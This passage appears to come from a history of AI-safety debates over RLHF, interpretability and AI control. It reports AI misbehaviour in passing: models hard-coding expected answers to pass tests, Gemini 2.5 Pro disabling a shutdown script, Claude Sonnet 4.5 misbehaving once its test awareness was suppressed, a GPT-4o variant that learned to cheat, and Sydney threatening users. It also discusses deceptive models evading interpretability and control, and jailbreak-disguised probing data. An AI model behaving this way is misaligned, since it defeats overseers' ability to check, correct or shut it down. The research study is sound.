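Shlegeris answered with the formula above. He argued that if developers penalise drift from the starting model, reinforcement learning only reweights that model's answers, and it isn't clear why this should be worse than picking the best of many. Until then, davidad hadn't known that developers used this kind of penalty, and learning this made him feel "slightly better about RLHF". Another participant, who had accepted davidad's argument, became much less sure of it for the same reason.

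But the formula doesn't make the two methods equally safe. One commenter imagined a million ordinary sentences with scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and a single bad one that the reward model mistakenly scores at 100,000. Picking at random from the sentences that score above 99 gives about a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting the bad one. Reinforcement learning tends to produce the bad one over and over, and it is very hard to set a penalty that prevents this. The danger therefore depends on how badly the reward model can go wrong, which the formula doesn't measure. An experiment cited in the thread found that when the two methods reached the same score, they did about equally well on a more reliable measure of quality, though reinforcement learning had drifted further to reach that score.

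### Segerie's list

In January 2023, Segerie gathered the objections from many posts and comments into a list of twenty numbered problems, plus a "problem 0", that RLHF is confusing. He wrote that junior researchers like himself had thought RLHF was a fairly good way to specify what an AI should do.

Several of the problems concern the people giving feedback. They make predictable mistakes, there may be too few experts to judge very advanced work, and some have to read horrifying material. OpenAI, for example, had sent a firm in Kenya tens of thousands of text snippets, some describing child abuse and torture. Other problems come from reinforcement learning, which may reward deception or make a model's reasoning harder to read. The remaining problems concern how a model will behave in situations unlike its training, and Segerie admits that every other known technique shares them.

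Segerie said how much each problem worried him. He was most concerned about ordinary failures, especially the tricks users had found for getting round ChatGPT's restrictions, although he expected better engineering to remove many of them. He thought deception and changes of situation were plausible dangers. He wasn't very worried about corrigibility, because letting people switch it off didn't seem complicated for a model to learn. Yudkowsky would strongly disagree. Segerie still concluded that RLHF in its simple form solved none of the problems on Yudkowsky's list.

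He also included one commenter's argument that RLHF is progress because developers can optimise an AI much harder against a learned reward than against a handwritten one before it goes wrong. The objection was that RLHF only gives a person a reward button, which is a very old idea, and leaves open when to press it. Both arguments are partly right. The backflip was a real improvement, but it came from a task where anyone could see whether the robot had succeeded.

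### Mode collapse and a public correction

*Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), by the pseudonymous researcher janus at the alignment company Conjecture, had given the critics their most vivid evidence. Mode collapse means that a model strongly favours a few outputs when many would be reasonable. janus compared davinci, an ordinary GPT-3 model, with text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions.

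When janus asked for a random whole number between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with slightly more on 42. The tuned model put much more probability on 97 than on other numbers. When asked to report the roll of a fair die, it gave the highest number the most probability. It answered the question "are bugs real?" almost identically every time, often assigning more than 99% probability to the next word. When janus changed a sentence in the middle of the answer, the model usually still reached the same ending.

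Raising the temperature, a setting that makes the choice of words more random, to 1.4 hardly changed the answers. At 1.9 they broke down into gibberish before any sensible alternatives appeared. janus concluded that training had done something more complicated than making the model's first choice more likely.

*Mysteries of mode collapse* also retells a story from Christiano. OpenAI had accidentally trained a model too hard against a reward for positive sentiment, and whatever story the model began, it ended up describing a wedding party. At least once, it finished the story early and started a new one that led to a wedding party.

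janus originally blamed RLHF for all this in the post's title, then learned from several sources that OpenAI hadn't trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF. Eleven days after the first post, janus published a separate one, *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, so that more people would see the correction. janus had talked to dozens of people over several months about the model's odd behaviour "due to RLHF" without anyone objecting, and apologised for helping to spread the mistake. janus changed the original post's title and put the correction at the top, but left the rest of the text alone.

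OpenAI soon published a description of its models, explaining that it had trained text-davinci-002 to imitate human-written examples and model outputs that labellers had rated 7 out of 7. Jan Leike of OpenAI added that those outputs came from a mix of earlier tuned models. If some of those models had been trained with RLHF, text-davinci-002 might have copied its fixed habits from them, but nobody outside OpenAI could check.

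In March 2023, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* reported a test of text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had in fact trained with RLHF. The model no longer showed the preference for 97, and on some prompts its choices were more varied than the untuned model's. A commenter wasn't convinced, because text-davinci-003 kept writing cheerful rhyming verse when asked for anything else, whereas text-davinci-002 switched forms easily. The commenter argued that measuring variety one word at a time can miss this kind of repetition, since a model could vary its words and still end every story with a wedding.

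Some loss of variety is also deliberate. Casper and colleagues point out that a model that is 90% sure the answer is "yes" should always say "probably", rather than "yes" nine times out of ten and "no" the tenth.

The correction therefore removed the evidence that RLHF specifically caused mode collapse, but not the evidence of mode collapse itself. This matters because some critics wanted developers to use imitation instead. Christiano told one of them that almost all of the differences they were worried about already appear when a model learns by imitating good examples. The correction spread less widely than the original claim. According to the March post, several later posts still assumed the connection between RLHF and mode collapse. *Generative AI mode collapse*, a page on Gwern's website, attributes the problem to both RLHF and instruction-tuning, which fits the evidence better.

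### Christiano's defence

In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) explained why he had worked on the method from 2017 to 2020 and said he still stood by the decision. He thought the simplest plausible approach to alignment was for people, perhaps with AI help, to judge an AI's actions by how much they expect to like the consequences, and to train the AI on those judgements. He expected simple versions to run into trouble, since consequences are hard to judge and an AI might turn on people too suddenly for them to correct it. But most machine learning researchers he talked to in 2017 took no interest in these deeper problems, because they thought training on expensive human judgements was impractical anyway. He wanted to get the basic method working so that people would start working on the deeper problems.

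Christiano had planned to test RLHF on language models in the first half of 2018 and to add his own more ambitious scheme by the end of that year. Both estimates were too optimistic by a factor of about 2.5. Geoffrey Irving, who joined OpenAI in mid-2017, built a larger team and finished the first language project in 2019. Christiano later took over the team, then left in early 2021 to return to theory.

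Christiano argued that few people will spend time on a speculative flaw in a method nobody has built, and that researchers learn more about how a system fails by building it. He said that debate, in which AIs argue in front of a human judge, uses the same machinery as RLHF. He also thought alignment researchers needed practice at getting ideas to work. Yudkowsky often dismissed plans as too complicated, but Christiano thought some of them were not much more complex than RLHF with AI assistants.

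Christiano then answered the charge that RLHF hides problems by making models look well behaved. He said that researchers can still train models without RLHF, and that it makes realistic examples of an AI misleading its overseers much easier to produce. He also argued that without RLHF, developers would have covered up the same problems with cruder tricks. He doubted that RLHF was less safe than imitation at the same level of usefulness, but was unsure. He accepted that most of the benefits would disappear if the whole approach couldn't work, and that this would be a powerful argument against him. But he hadn't found the case for that convincing. In his view, the arguments mostly concerned AI beyond human level, without showing how far beyond, and they made deceptive AI plausible without raising its probability from 50% to 90%.

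The complaint that RLHF sped up AI took up the most space. Christiano argued that RLHF wasn't yet very important commercially, that companies would have adopted it once it became so, and that holding it back would only have let people underestimate AI for longer and then catch up abruptly. In a footnote he guessed that his work at OpenAI had put him among the 100 people who did most to accelerate AI, but not the top 10. He thought he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent over those years and brought powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days.

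### Habryka's ten billion dollars

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, was "very confused" by the claim that RLHF had little commercial importance. ChatGPT had just become a huge success, and as far as he could see RLHF was almost the only difference between it and GPT-3. He guessed that ChatGPT had advanced AI development as much as $10 billion of extra investment would have, by starting a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's value, and that most of this effect came from RLHF. For two years he had been telling people that RLHF was removing an obstacle to selling AI. He recalled Christiano answering that if this were true, people who cared more about profit would already be working on it.

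Christiano answered that ChatGPT was popular because it was a free chatbot that anyone could use, and because the public hadn't noticed how good language models had become. He thought a model trained on good example conversations would have had much the same effect. In his view, the public was going to find out what AI could do anyway, at the latest when GPT-4 came out.

Part of the disagreement was about definitions. Habryka was counting $200–500 billion of AI investment in 2023, including spending inside the large technology companies. Christiano said he would probably agree with the estimate of an extra $10 billion on that basis. He estimated that releasing ChatGPT shortened the time until AGI by one to four weeks. Habryka estimated eight to sixteen weeks, because he thought this money was aimed more directly at AGI than most and saw a small chance of a much larger effect on competition.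 All of these numbers are guesses, but the exchange narrowed the dispute from whether $10 billion was absurd to a difference of about four to eight times between their estimates in weeks.

The dispute didn't settle how much of ChatGPT's effect was due to RLHF. The obvious test is to compare text-davinci-002 with text-davinci-003, and Christiano had seen comparisons that showed a real but modest difference. But the two models may have differed in other ways, including their data, and a benchmark doesn't show which model a company would be willing to release to the public.

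In February 2023 Habryka thought he had better evidence in Microsoft's new Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, which was insulting and threatening its users. Gwern had guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Habryka called the result commercially unviable and predicted that Microsoft would need RLHF to fix it. Someone replied that Microsoft had probably just done the training badly, since Sydney repeated itself in a way that other models without RLHF did not. Habryka offered to bet on it. If Gwern's guess was right, Bing is suggestive evidence for Habryka's side, because avoiding terrible answers matters more to a company than slightly improving the average one.

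Another commenter argued that Christiano's work on RLHF either made no difference, because others would have developed it anyway, or did harm by advancing AI. Christiano replied that doing things sooner matters, as it does in most of science, and that harm has to be weighed against benefit.

This answers the dilemma well, but it makes the case for RLHF depend on what researchers did with the extra time. Christiano's most important concession was that most of the follow-up work hadn't gone well on models as large as GPT-3 and seemed to have started working only later. He had expected debate and similar schemes to become interesting with much smaller models, and had been wrong by about two orders of magnitude. Researchers could have waited for someone else to develop RLHF and worked on something better suited to small models in the meantime. He called this the most compelling argument against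 the work's impact, and it was at least as strong as any his critics made in the thread.

### The critique becomes a paper

Casper and colleagues brought the critique into the academic literature in July 2023. Their paper, which has 32 authors including Segerie, appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. They divide the problems with RLHF into 13 "tractable" problems, which better practice could address, and 10 "fundamental" problems, which nobody can fully overcome without using a different method or adding other safeguards. The forum threads had no such division, and the paper describes the boundary as soft. Casper and colleagues class mode collapse as tractable.

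Two of the fundamental problems in the paper are ones Shlegeris had raised about oversight, and the paper cites experiments that support them. In one study, people with unlimited time to check a model's summaries missed more than half of the critical errors. In another, people overlooked security flaws that an AI assistant had introduced into code. The paper also discusses questions the Forum had mostly ignored, such as whose preferences a company collects. Labellers agreed with each other, or with the researchers, only 63–77% of the time, and the usual method treats disagreement as noise, so the majority's preferences prevail.

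Comparisons also lose information about how much better one answer is than another. Suppose the judge always scores type A answers at 1. Type B answers are worth 10, but the judge recognises this only 40% of the time and otherwise scores them at 0. The judge then prefers A in 60% of comparisons, so the reward model learns to favour A, even though the judge's own scores for B average 4.

Casper and colleagues want companies to combine RLHF with other safeguards that fail in different ways, and to disclose more about how they use it. They don't recommend giving it up. Their position is close to what Shlegeris and Christiano had said, and much milder than the view that the early research should never have happened. The paper doesn't address that view.

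Researchers have since made some of the worries more exact. In AXRP's *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons* (2024), Emmons describes an attempt to work out mathematically how training a model on human feedback could produce deception. He wanted to replace speculation with a precise account of how such failures might happen in systems already in use.

### Whether feedback is enough now

Human preferences are now one of several sources of reward. The RLHF Book lecture *On "Preferences" and Preference Data* describes preferences as a way to cover cases with no correct answer, such as which of two poems is better. For mathematics and programming, developers can reward a model when its answer is right or its code passes a test.

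This avoids the problem of a labeller who can't check the date of a bridge, but not the more general problem that a reward is only a proxy for what people want. The models that wrote expected answers into their code in 2025 only had to pass a test, not fool a human judge.

Developers have also replaced some of the human judges with AI ones, a method called RLAIF. An AI compares answers using written principles, and its choices train the reward model. Segerie thought this might solve all the problems he had raised about human labellers. One critic of RLHF has since argued that human feedback must be the worse method, because Claude is probably better aligned than other models and Anthropic uses less human feedback and more AI feedback. But companies differ in many other ways, and an AI judge can make systematic mistakes too.

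DeepMind's July 2026 summary is the most direct recent statement from a laboratory team. The team has moved to studying current Gemini models, which suggests that it thinks they are worth learning from, as Christiano argued in 2023. But nothing in its work on MONA, or on keeping chains of thought readable (the seventh problem on Segerie's list), suggests that it considers ordinary feedback training sufficient.

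### Who changed what

The dispute's clearest effect on research was on the academic paper. A reader commented under its announcement that Segerie's compendium was the most thorough earlier analysis of RLHF's problems. A member of the team replied that Segerie was a co-author and that they had paid particular attention to his post when designing the paper. Segerie had built his list partly from Shlegeris's post and davidad's reply to it. In these disputes, people rarely say that a forum post influenced their own work. The post affected how the survey was organised, but the team may well have decided independently of him to write one.

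Several people changed what they said. janus withdrew a causal claim and davidad softened slightly. Christiano added his footnote long after the post, partly in response to Habryka. In it he conceded that his work had in some sense been a big acceleration and that it was wrong to dismiss it as "not that important", but he still didn't consider a week's acceleration a major harm. Habryka raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by half after reading that it had reached 100 million monthly users, not because of anything Christiano wrote.

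No laboratory cited the exchange as a reason to change its training. Christiano had left OpenAI two years before he defended his work there, so the argument can't explain his departure. When Shlegeris wrote his post, OpenAI's alignment plan already emphasised using AI to help human judges. The later moves towards AI judges and automatic tests have an obvious commercial explanation, since both are cheaper than paying experts to read answers.

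## The dispute over whether interpretability helps

Two research teams changed direction during the dispute over interpretability, and people from both explained why. Redwood Research gave up interpretability after its work on causal scrubbing. Google DeepMind's interpretability team cut back its main line of work in 2025, then gave up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie published a long critique in August 2023, between the two changes, that anticipated some of the DeepMind team's later conclusions. It isn't clear that his critique influenced either change much.

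### What people hoped to get from it

Mechanistic interpretability is the most ambitious kind of interpretability. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, describes its aim as completely specifying what a network computes, possibly as explicitly as pseudocode would. Researchers usually look for features and circuits. A feature is something the network represents, such as a curve or a question mark, and a circuit is a group of connected parts that does one job. For example, the parts of GPT-2 small that complete a sentence with "Mary" form a circuit.

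A theory of impact explains how a piece of research would make AI less dangerous. Neel Nanda, then at Anthropic, collected 19 of them in *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* (2022). For example, interpretability might let developers inspect a model for deception before releasing it, or predict what larger models will do. It might give regulators something to check, or let people learn what an AI has discovered by looking inside it, without letting it act. Nanda called these scattered, early-stage thoughts, and later said the list had taken him one to three hours.

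### Segerie's case against the list

In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023), Segerie answered nearly every item. He said he had deliberately overstated his claims so that readers would have something precise to disagree with.

Segerie's general objection was that whatever you want from interpretability, you can probably get it more easily some other way. He argued that regulators can test what a model does, and that anyone who wants to predict future models can read the latest machine learning papers. Nanda had cited induction heads, the parts of a language model that continue a repeated pattern by copying what came after it last time. They appear suddenly during training, which suggested that interpretability could warn of sudden gains in ability. Segerie replied that researchers had seen the jump in ability by measuring the model's performance, and that interpretability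 had only explained it afterwards.

Segerie spent longest on deception, which he thought was the main reason people work on interpretability. Evan Hubinger had described eight levels of interpretability, of which only the top two would help against a deceptive model. Segerie thought the field had reached level 2 and was already getting negative results at level 4. He also quoted Hubinger's point that a deceptive model needn't be thinking about deception when someone inspects it. A model that has never had a chance to seize power may have no plan for doing so, just as a factory cleaning robot has no plan for what to do in a jungle.

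One popular idea was to list every feature in a model and look for dangerous ones, which Nanda called enumerative safety. Segerie thought it was doomed. A feature that responds to guns may mean that the model is dangerous, or only that it can recognise a gun. The abilities people worry about, such as hacking, are made of many harmless parts. A model's awareness of its own situation might consist of knowing the date, the place and what the user wants, and a model without that knowledge would be much less useful. Nobody had a good definition of a feature, either. One reader replied that "gene" and "species" are fuzzy too and biologists learned a lot with them anyway, but this doesn't address the difficulty of telling whether a feature is dangerous.

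Segerie also doubted that full reverse engineering would help. The study of GPT-2 small explains why the model outputs "Mary" rather than "John", but not why those two names were the candidates. It covers a single word from a small model, and he thought a proper explanation of the circuit and the method would take a three-hour video. If somebody turned GPT-4 into readable code, he thought the code itself would be dangerous, because people could use it to build something stronger.

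Segerie also worried that too many people were going into interpretability. In June 2023, 14 of the 16 final projects at ARENA, a training course for alignment engineers, were on interpretability. Hackathons on the subject drew about three times as many participants as others. Segerie had taught some of these newcomers himself, and said he had sent too many of them into the field. He wanted more work on governance and on keeping models' reasoning in plain English.

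### The replies

Richard Ngo strongly disagreed. He thought Segerie was using the wrong kind of reasoning for new science, since nobody could have listed the uses of electricity before knowing what it was. Segerie replied that this "proves too much", because the same argument would protect any research programme from criticism. Ngo then said that a promising subject has deep problems, striking phenomena and quick feedback from experiments, and he thought interpretability had all three.

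The best example in the thread was a network trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. Nobody had shown it a board, but it had built an internal record of which squares were occupied and by which player. When researchers altered the record, the network's predicted moves changed. This is a real discovery about what networks learn, and several commenters said that existing theories of deep learning hadn't led them to expect it. But it is only weak evidence about whether anyone could find a hidden aim in a network. Another commenter compared this to superconductors, where explaining how one works and designing one that a factory can produce are separate problems, and people can fail at either for decades.

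Ngo's argument resembles Christiano's complaint that Yudkowsky dismissed interpretability without allowing for what future researchers might invent. It has the same weakness of giving no idea when to stop the research.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood thought that for mechanistic interpretability to be useful, someone should be able to pick almost any part of a model at random and explain it very well. He meant, roughly, that an AI built from the explanations should perform as well as the original would if trained with 90% of the computing power. He estimated that the explanations for a model with a trillion parameters would run to at least 100 million words, or 200,000 pages. The best-known work on how image networks detect curves explained about half of what it should have by the usual measure. He thought the figure was probably well under 10% by his own measure. He was more hopeful about methods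 that start from a model's overall behaviour and work down.

Rohin Shah, speaking for himself rather than DeepMind, mostly agreed with Greenblatt about this narrow kind of interpretability. He saw his team's broader work as a bet on producing tools that other safety methods could use. For instance, in a debate between two AIs, each might be able to point out what the other was really thinking about. He was keen to try interpretability on practical tasks, even where other methods might do better. His reason was that a task "keeps you honest", since you fail if you don't understand the model.

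Shah also pointed out that two of Segerie's objections would apply to nearly all attempts to build aligned models. These were that others could use the results to build more capable AI, and that training against a safety tool teaches the model to fool it. Shah suggested a title that attacked alignment research in general. Segerie mostly conceded the point. He thought most alignment work mattered less than governance, and had chosen interpretability partly because it was a narrow topic for practising his writing.

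Hubinger objected that Segerie had quoted him on how hard it is to catch deception with interpretability, but not on the alternatives, which he considered harder. He argued that a model needn't write its deception down legibly, and that if it did, training it to stop might just make it better at hiding. He hoped interpretability would let developers select directly for the right kind of thinking. But Yudkowsky argues in his lethality 27 that training against what interpretability tools detect has the same problem, and Hubinger didn't explain in his comment why a model would find its thoughts harder to disguise than its words.

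Segerie's point about newcomers got the most agreement. Ngo accepted that, on these figures, too many newcomers were probably choosing interpretability. The person who had run ARENA objected that the projects were meant to teach engineering and that he had chosen interpretability over a career in finance, not over other safety research.

Segerie thanked Nanda for feedback on the post. Nanda later reviewed his own list and wrote that he largely agreed with Ngo's and Shah's responses.

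### Redwood had already left

Researchers use causal scrubbing to test an explanation of a network's behaviour. They take the internal values that shouldn't matter if the explanation is right, and replace them with values from other inputs. The network should then do about as well as before. On a very small, two-layer model, Redwood's researchers revised their explanation four times and recovered 86% of the performance. They didn't expect to reach explanations that were fully specific or that a person could fully understand.

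The team member who reviewed the work for LessWrong, speaking only for themselves, still thought it was the most reasonable way to measure how much of a behaviour someone has explained, but wrote that its negative results "led to us abandoning work on interpretability a few months later".

Segerie's critique can't have caused Redwood to stop, because he wrote in it that he suspected Redwood already had. He guessed that Redwood had found it could do whatever it wanted without interpretability, while the reviewer gives the results as the reason. Both could be true, since a team disappointed by its explanations will also start to notice the alternatives. The review is one person's recollection, but the reviewer took part in the work, and the cause they give came shortly before the decision.

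### DeepMind's test of sparse autoencoders

Single neurons are hard to interpret because a network seems to store more concepts than it has neurons, so each neuron takes part in several. Researchers call this superposition. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that tries to undo it. It takes the network's internal values at some point, written as a list of numbers x, and rebuilds them as a sum

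x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … 

Each d is a fixed direction that the SAE has learned, and each f measures how strongly that direction is present. There may be over a hundred thousand of these "latents", but training pushes nearly all of the f's to zero on any given word, by minimising something like

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of latents that aren't zero)

where λ sets how heavily to penalise extra latents. The hope is that each latent will turn out to mean one thing.

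By 2024 sparse autoencoders (SAEs) were the favourite method in interpretability. A researcher who had written an early post on SAEs expected them to stay central for the foreseeable future. Segerie wrote in the annual review that some claims in his critique were now incorrect. He had become more optimistic about interpretability, mainly because of SAEs, though he still saw big problems with them and stood by his view of what the community should prioritise.

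Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025), the DeepMind team that included Nanda and Shah, had put a lot of effort into SAEs but weren't sure how well they worked, because nobody has a list of the true concepts in a language model to compare the latents with. So they chose a practical task, detecting harmful user requests.

1. They took harmful requests from one public dataset and harmless ones from another, and ran them through Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google.
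2. They disguised some of the harmful requests with jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting round a model's restrictions. They also made some alarming requests innocent, for example by asking only how many words the text contained.
3. They trained detectors on 4,046 of these examples. One kind, a linear probe, computes a weighted sum of all the model's internal values at one layer. Another kind could use only a few SAE latents.
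4. They tested the detectors on 3,850 new examples from other datasets, with jailbreaks and innocent disguises that hadn't appeared in training.

The team expected the SAE detectors to perform best in step 4, because a detector that uses a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to fit accidental patterns in the training data.

The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training data and above 0.999 on the new examples, where the score is the chance that the detector ranks a random harmful request above a random harmless one. A single latent couldn't even fit the training data. About 20 latents could, and they also worked on fresh examples of the familiar kind, but they did distinctly worse on the new kinds. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap. The SAEs also seemed to discard relevant information. When the team ran a linear probe on the rebuilt values x̂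 instead of x, the score fell by about 0.002 on familiar examples and 0.048 on the new ones.

The comparison was slightly unfair to SAEs. In an early version, one of the best latents for telling the two datasets apart responded to question marks, because only the harmless requests included questions. The team might never have noticed this and similar faults without the SAEs, and fixing them also helped the linear probe.

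Smith and colleagues called the results disheartening but not enough to change direction on their own, and they also gave weight to similar failures elsewhere. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) had compared SAE detectors with ordinary ones and found that simple methods could match SAEs where SAEs seemed to have an advantage. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they recalled promising results that disappeared whenever they tried hard to find a strong alternative, and said "we really wanted SAEs to win!" Their finding is more credible because they hoped for the opposite, but it isn't quite independent of Smith and colleagues' results, since Nanda and Rajamanoharan worked on both studies.

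The DeepMind team gave basic research on SAEs a lower priority. They thought the field had put too much into SAEs, though they didn't think SAEs were useless. They also cautioned against concluding too much from one task. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would have struggled, and they were less sure than before that an ideal SAE should have performed best.

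### The pragmatic turn

At the end of November 2025, Nanda's team announced a larger change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). The team had stopped aiming for complete reverse engineering. It now starts from a problem that matters for making AGI go well and finds a "proxy task" that measures progress on it using today's models. It then tries the simplest methods first, including ones that don't look inside the model. Nanda used an example from Anthropic in a talk on the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025).

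Anthropic's alignment tests had found no misbehaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the model had also become much better at recognising a test and picking the most ethical action. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic used a single pair of contrasting prompts to suppress the model's awareness of being tested through activation steering, the method Turner's group had developed from the maze experiments. The model then misbehaved about 8% of the time. Sparse autoencoders, on which the field had worked far harder, did no better.

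Another of the team's examples involved no interpretability. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished some maths problems, even when asked to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its chain of thought and found that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they told it that shutdown took absolute precedence, it always complied, and they investigated no further.

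The team gave several reasons for the change:

- More capable models show behaviour worth studying, such as evaluation awareness and hints of scheming, which earlier models didn't.
- Ambitious interpretability, their own and other people's, had made disappointing progress.
- Most existing techniques struggle with large models that reason at length and use tools.
- They wanted work that would pay off within about ten years, and put enough weight on AGI in two to five years to favour quick results.

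They criticised their own 2024 work for judging SAEs by how accurately the SAEs rebuilt a model's internal values with few latents, without knowing how much accuracy would make them useful. They also felt they had learned little, in the first six months after Anthropic's main paper on SAEs, about whether the approach could work.

Segerie made some of these points in 2023. He doubted that reverse engineering had a clear end point, recommended reading the chain of thought, and complained that people held interpretability to lower standards than other methods. But he wanted many interpretability researchers to work on something else, while the team still thinks people who know how to work with a model's internals have an advantage. He called the maze experiments promising but doubted that steering counted as interpretability. The team agrees that steering isn't mechanistic interpretability but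 doesn't think the distinction matters.

### Those who still want the whole explanation

Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, reported that Nanda now thinks the most ambitious version of interpretability is probably dead. Others disagree. A commenter under *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that the benefits of the most important breakthroughs are nearly impossible to work out in advance, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin considering only plans that would work within ten years. Ngo had made much the same argument to Segerie. The team answers that even long-term research goes faster with stepping stones, and that basic science without them "feels like fumbling in the dark".

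*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a later post on the EA Forum, objects more specifically that interpretability takes extra effort and, under the new rules, has to beat easier methods that ignore a model's internals. The techniques that win this comparison survive, but they may not be the ones that produced any understanding. This is a real danger if today's easier methods can already do every task. The team would presumably reply that a task can test understanding. In one of their favourite examples, researchers trained a hidden goal into a model, and other researchers who hadn't been told the goal had to find it.

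Some defenders were answering a stronger claim, that interpretability can't work even in principle. *Against blanket arguments against interpretability* accepts that a model could in theory hide deception so well that nobody could tell it from harmless noise. It denies that training would produce such a model, because the algorithms networks learn are of a special, less deceptive kind. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, by a researcher at Stanford, suggests that even someone who would rather wait and see should hope that somebody else is betting on the research now.

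SAEs have had some successes that support the ambitious camp's case. A commenter on Segerie's post cited an experiment in which OpenAI's researchers examined a version of GPT-4o that had learned to cheat at its tasks. Their main test found no misalignment, but an SAE latent linked to a "toxic persona" was more active than in the original model. Segerie had claimed that interpretability was nowhere near detecting deception, and the commenter thought this result made the claim out of date. The SAE did detect something the main test missed, but that is still some way short of detecting when a model is lying.

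*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a less encouraging result, from a test of four leading SAE designs on artificial data built from known features. Three of the designs recovered only 7–9% of those features, while accounting for about 71% of the variation in the data. This supports the DeepMind team's complaint that a good reconstruction score needn't mean much. The test covers one method on artificial data, and somebody committed to full reverse engineering could reasonably take the result as a reason to look for a better method.

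### Argument or results

Nanda's case is the best test of whether Segerie's arguments changed anyone's research, because he knew them well. He discussed the critique before it came out and afterwards sided with its opponents, and his team then spent much of 2024 on SAEs. The team changed their minds after running experiments, and said they would have struggled to reach the same conclusion with any confidence without that work. They didn't cite Segerie's critique as a reason for either decision. They did credit "the thoughts of many others" in academia and the safety community with helping them towards the pragmatic approach, but didn't say which ones.

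Faster AI progress doesn't explain the decision about SAEs very well, because the detector test used a fairly small model and could have had the same result a year earlier. It explains the wider change in late 2025 much better, since the team now mostly studies evaluation awareness and long chains of thought. The team gave both faster progress and disappointment with earlier work as reasons for that change, and outsiders can't separate their effects.

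Argument may still have influenced the choice of test. The DeepMind team could have gone on improving reconstruction scores, so they needed some reason to compare SAEs with a linear probe on a practical task instead. Segerie, borrowing from Stephen Casper, had said that interpretability should face the same comparisons as everything else. Shah, who co-authored the test, had replied that practical tasks keep researchers honest. However, he seems to have held that view before he read the critique, and the team took more than a year to act on it.

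Segerie's readers reported mixed effects. One, who began thinking seriously about interpretability in mid-2023, ranked the post as perhaps the third biggest influence on them, because engaging with an opposing view sharpened their own. By 2025 they disagreed with many of its claims. Another had been considering more interpretability work and read the post to give Segerie a chance to talk them out of it. "It mostly didn't", they wrote, because much of the argument was that existing work was unimpressive, and they thought people could just do better work.

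## The dispute over AI control

Redwood Research, which gave up interpretability after its disappointing results with causal scrubbing, became the main centre of research on AI control. Control is meant to keep AI use safe even if the AIs are misaligned and trying to get round their developers' safety measures. The introduction to *How useful is "AI Control" as a framing on AI X-Risk?*, an early public dialogue on the agenda, contrasts this with alignment research, which tries to make AIs less likely to have such aims.

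John Wentworth thinks control addresses only a small part of the danger. In January 2025 he argued that early AIs are much more likely to doom people by giving them bad alignment research than by plotting against them. Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood disagreed. The two sides identified what they disagreed about but never fully debated it.

### Looking under the streetlight

A few weeks earlier, in *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), Wentworth had compared most alignment researchers to the drunk in an old joke, who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there. He uses "streetlighting" to mean choosing problems because they are easy, whether or not humanity's survival depends on them.

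He gave two explanations. The first is selection. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem in ARC's report, correctly realises that she is getting nowhere, and moves to governance. Bob spends the same months on debate between AIs and gets some small results, so he carries on and funders keep paying him. Over time, the field becomes mostly people like Bob. The second is that people flinch. Carol reaches the hard part of Alice's problem, sees no way to start, and within seconds turns back to something easier. Afterwards she rationalises the choice, for example by saying that her work will help with near-term AIs, which will then solve the harder problems.

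Wentworth wanted the field to recruit people with roughly the technical skill of a physics postdoc, and thought they should form a mostly separate community. He largely blamed recruitment through effective altruism student groups for the existing problem.

None of this shows that Bob's work is useless. Wentworth admitted that selection would favour easy problems even if they were the right ones to work on. He took it as given that most researchers were streetlighting, linked to older posts for the arguments, and apologised to the researchers for talking about them as if they were children. He said that answering every researcher's reasons would take hundreds of pages, which nobody was going to write.

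In the annual review, one user gave the post −4, saying that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is people sensibly prioritising problems they can make progress on. They thought most of the post read like someone with a taste for physics complaining about other people's taste. Another user gave it +4 and found the account of flinching insightful, but thought people with good research taste could also do great work by following their curiosity.

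A commenter elsewhere, who shared Wentworth's worries about the hard problems, complained that people in Wentworth's camp kept saying a project ignored the hard part without connecting this to the details of the research, often apparently without having read the paper. The commenter had seen researchers listen, and even change the direction of their work, when somebody did make that connection. The commenter considered Wentworth's later post on control an exception to the complaint and a big step in the right direction.

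### The argument from slop

In *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025), Wentworth starts from Redwood's own description of its agenda. He says that practically all control research deals only with scheming, in which an AI deliberately deceives its developers to pursue aims they would reject. He says this research is also meant only for early transformative AI, which is roughly as capable as a person and could greatly speed up research, and not for anything much stronger.

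His toy model has just two stages, early transformative AI and then superintelligence. He expects superintelligence to kill or permanently disempower everyone unless somebody first solves some hard technical problems that nobody currently knows how to solve. As he understands it, the hope behind control is that people can use the early AI to solve them. He thinks the most typical way for this to fail is as follows:

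1. A company builds an early transformative AI, and its alignment team asks the AI how to align a superintelligence.
2. The AI produces slop, Wentworth's word for research that looks good but is wrong in ways that are hard to check.
3. The team can't test the proposal without building a superintelligence. Its members have only ever worked on aligning weaker AI, so they are poor judges of it.
4. They conclude that they have solved the problem, and the company goes ahead.
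5. By the time anybody notices the mistake, if anybody does, it is too late.

Wentworth concludes that control research does little about the main risk, because the AI in this story isn't plotting anything and could produce the same slop even under perfect control. He notes that many researchers put the chance of doom at 2–20% because they think that is how likely an early AI is to scheme successfully. He finds this range sensible for scheming, but thinks most of the danger comes from other sources.

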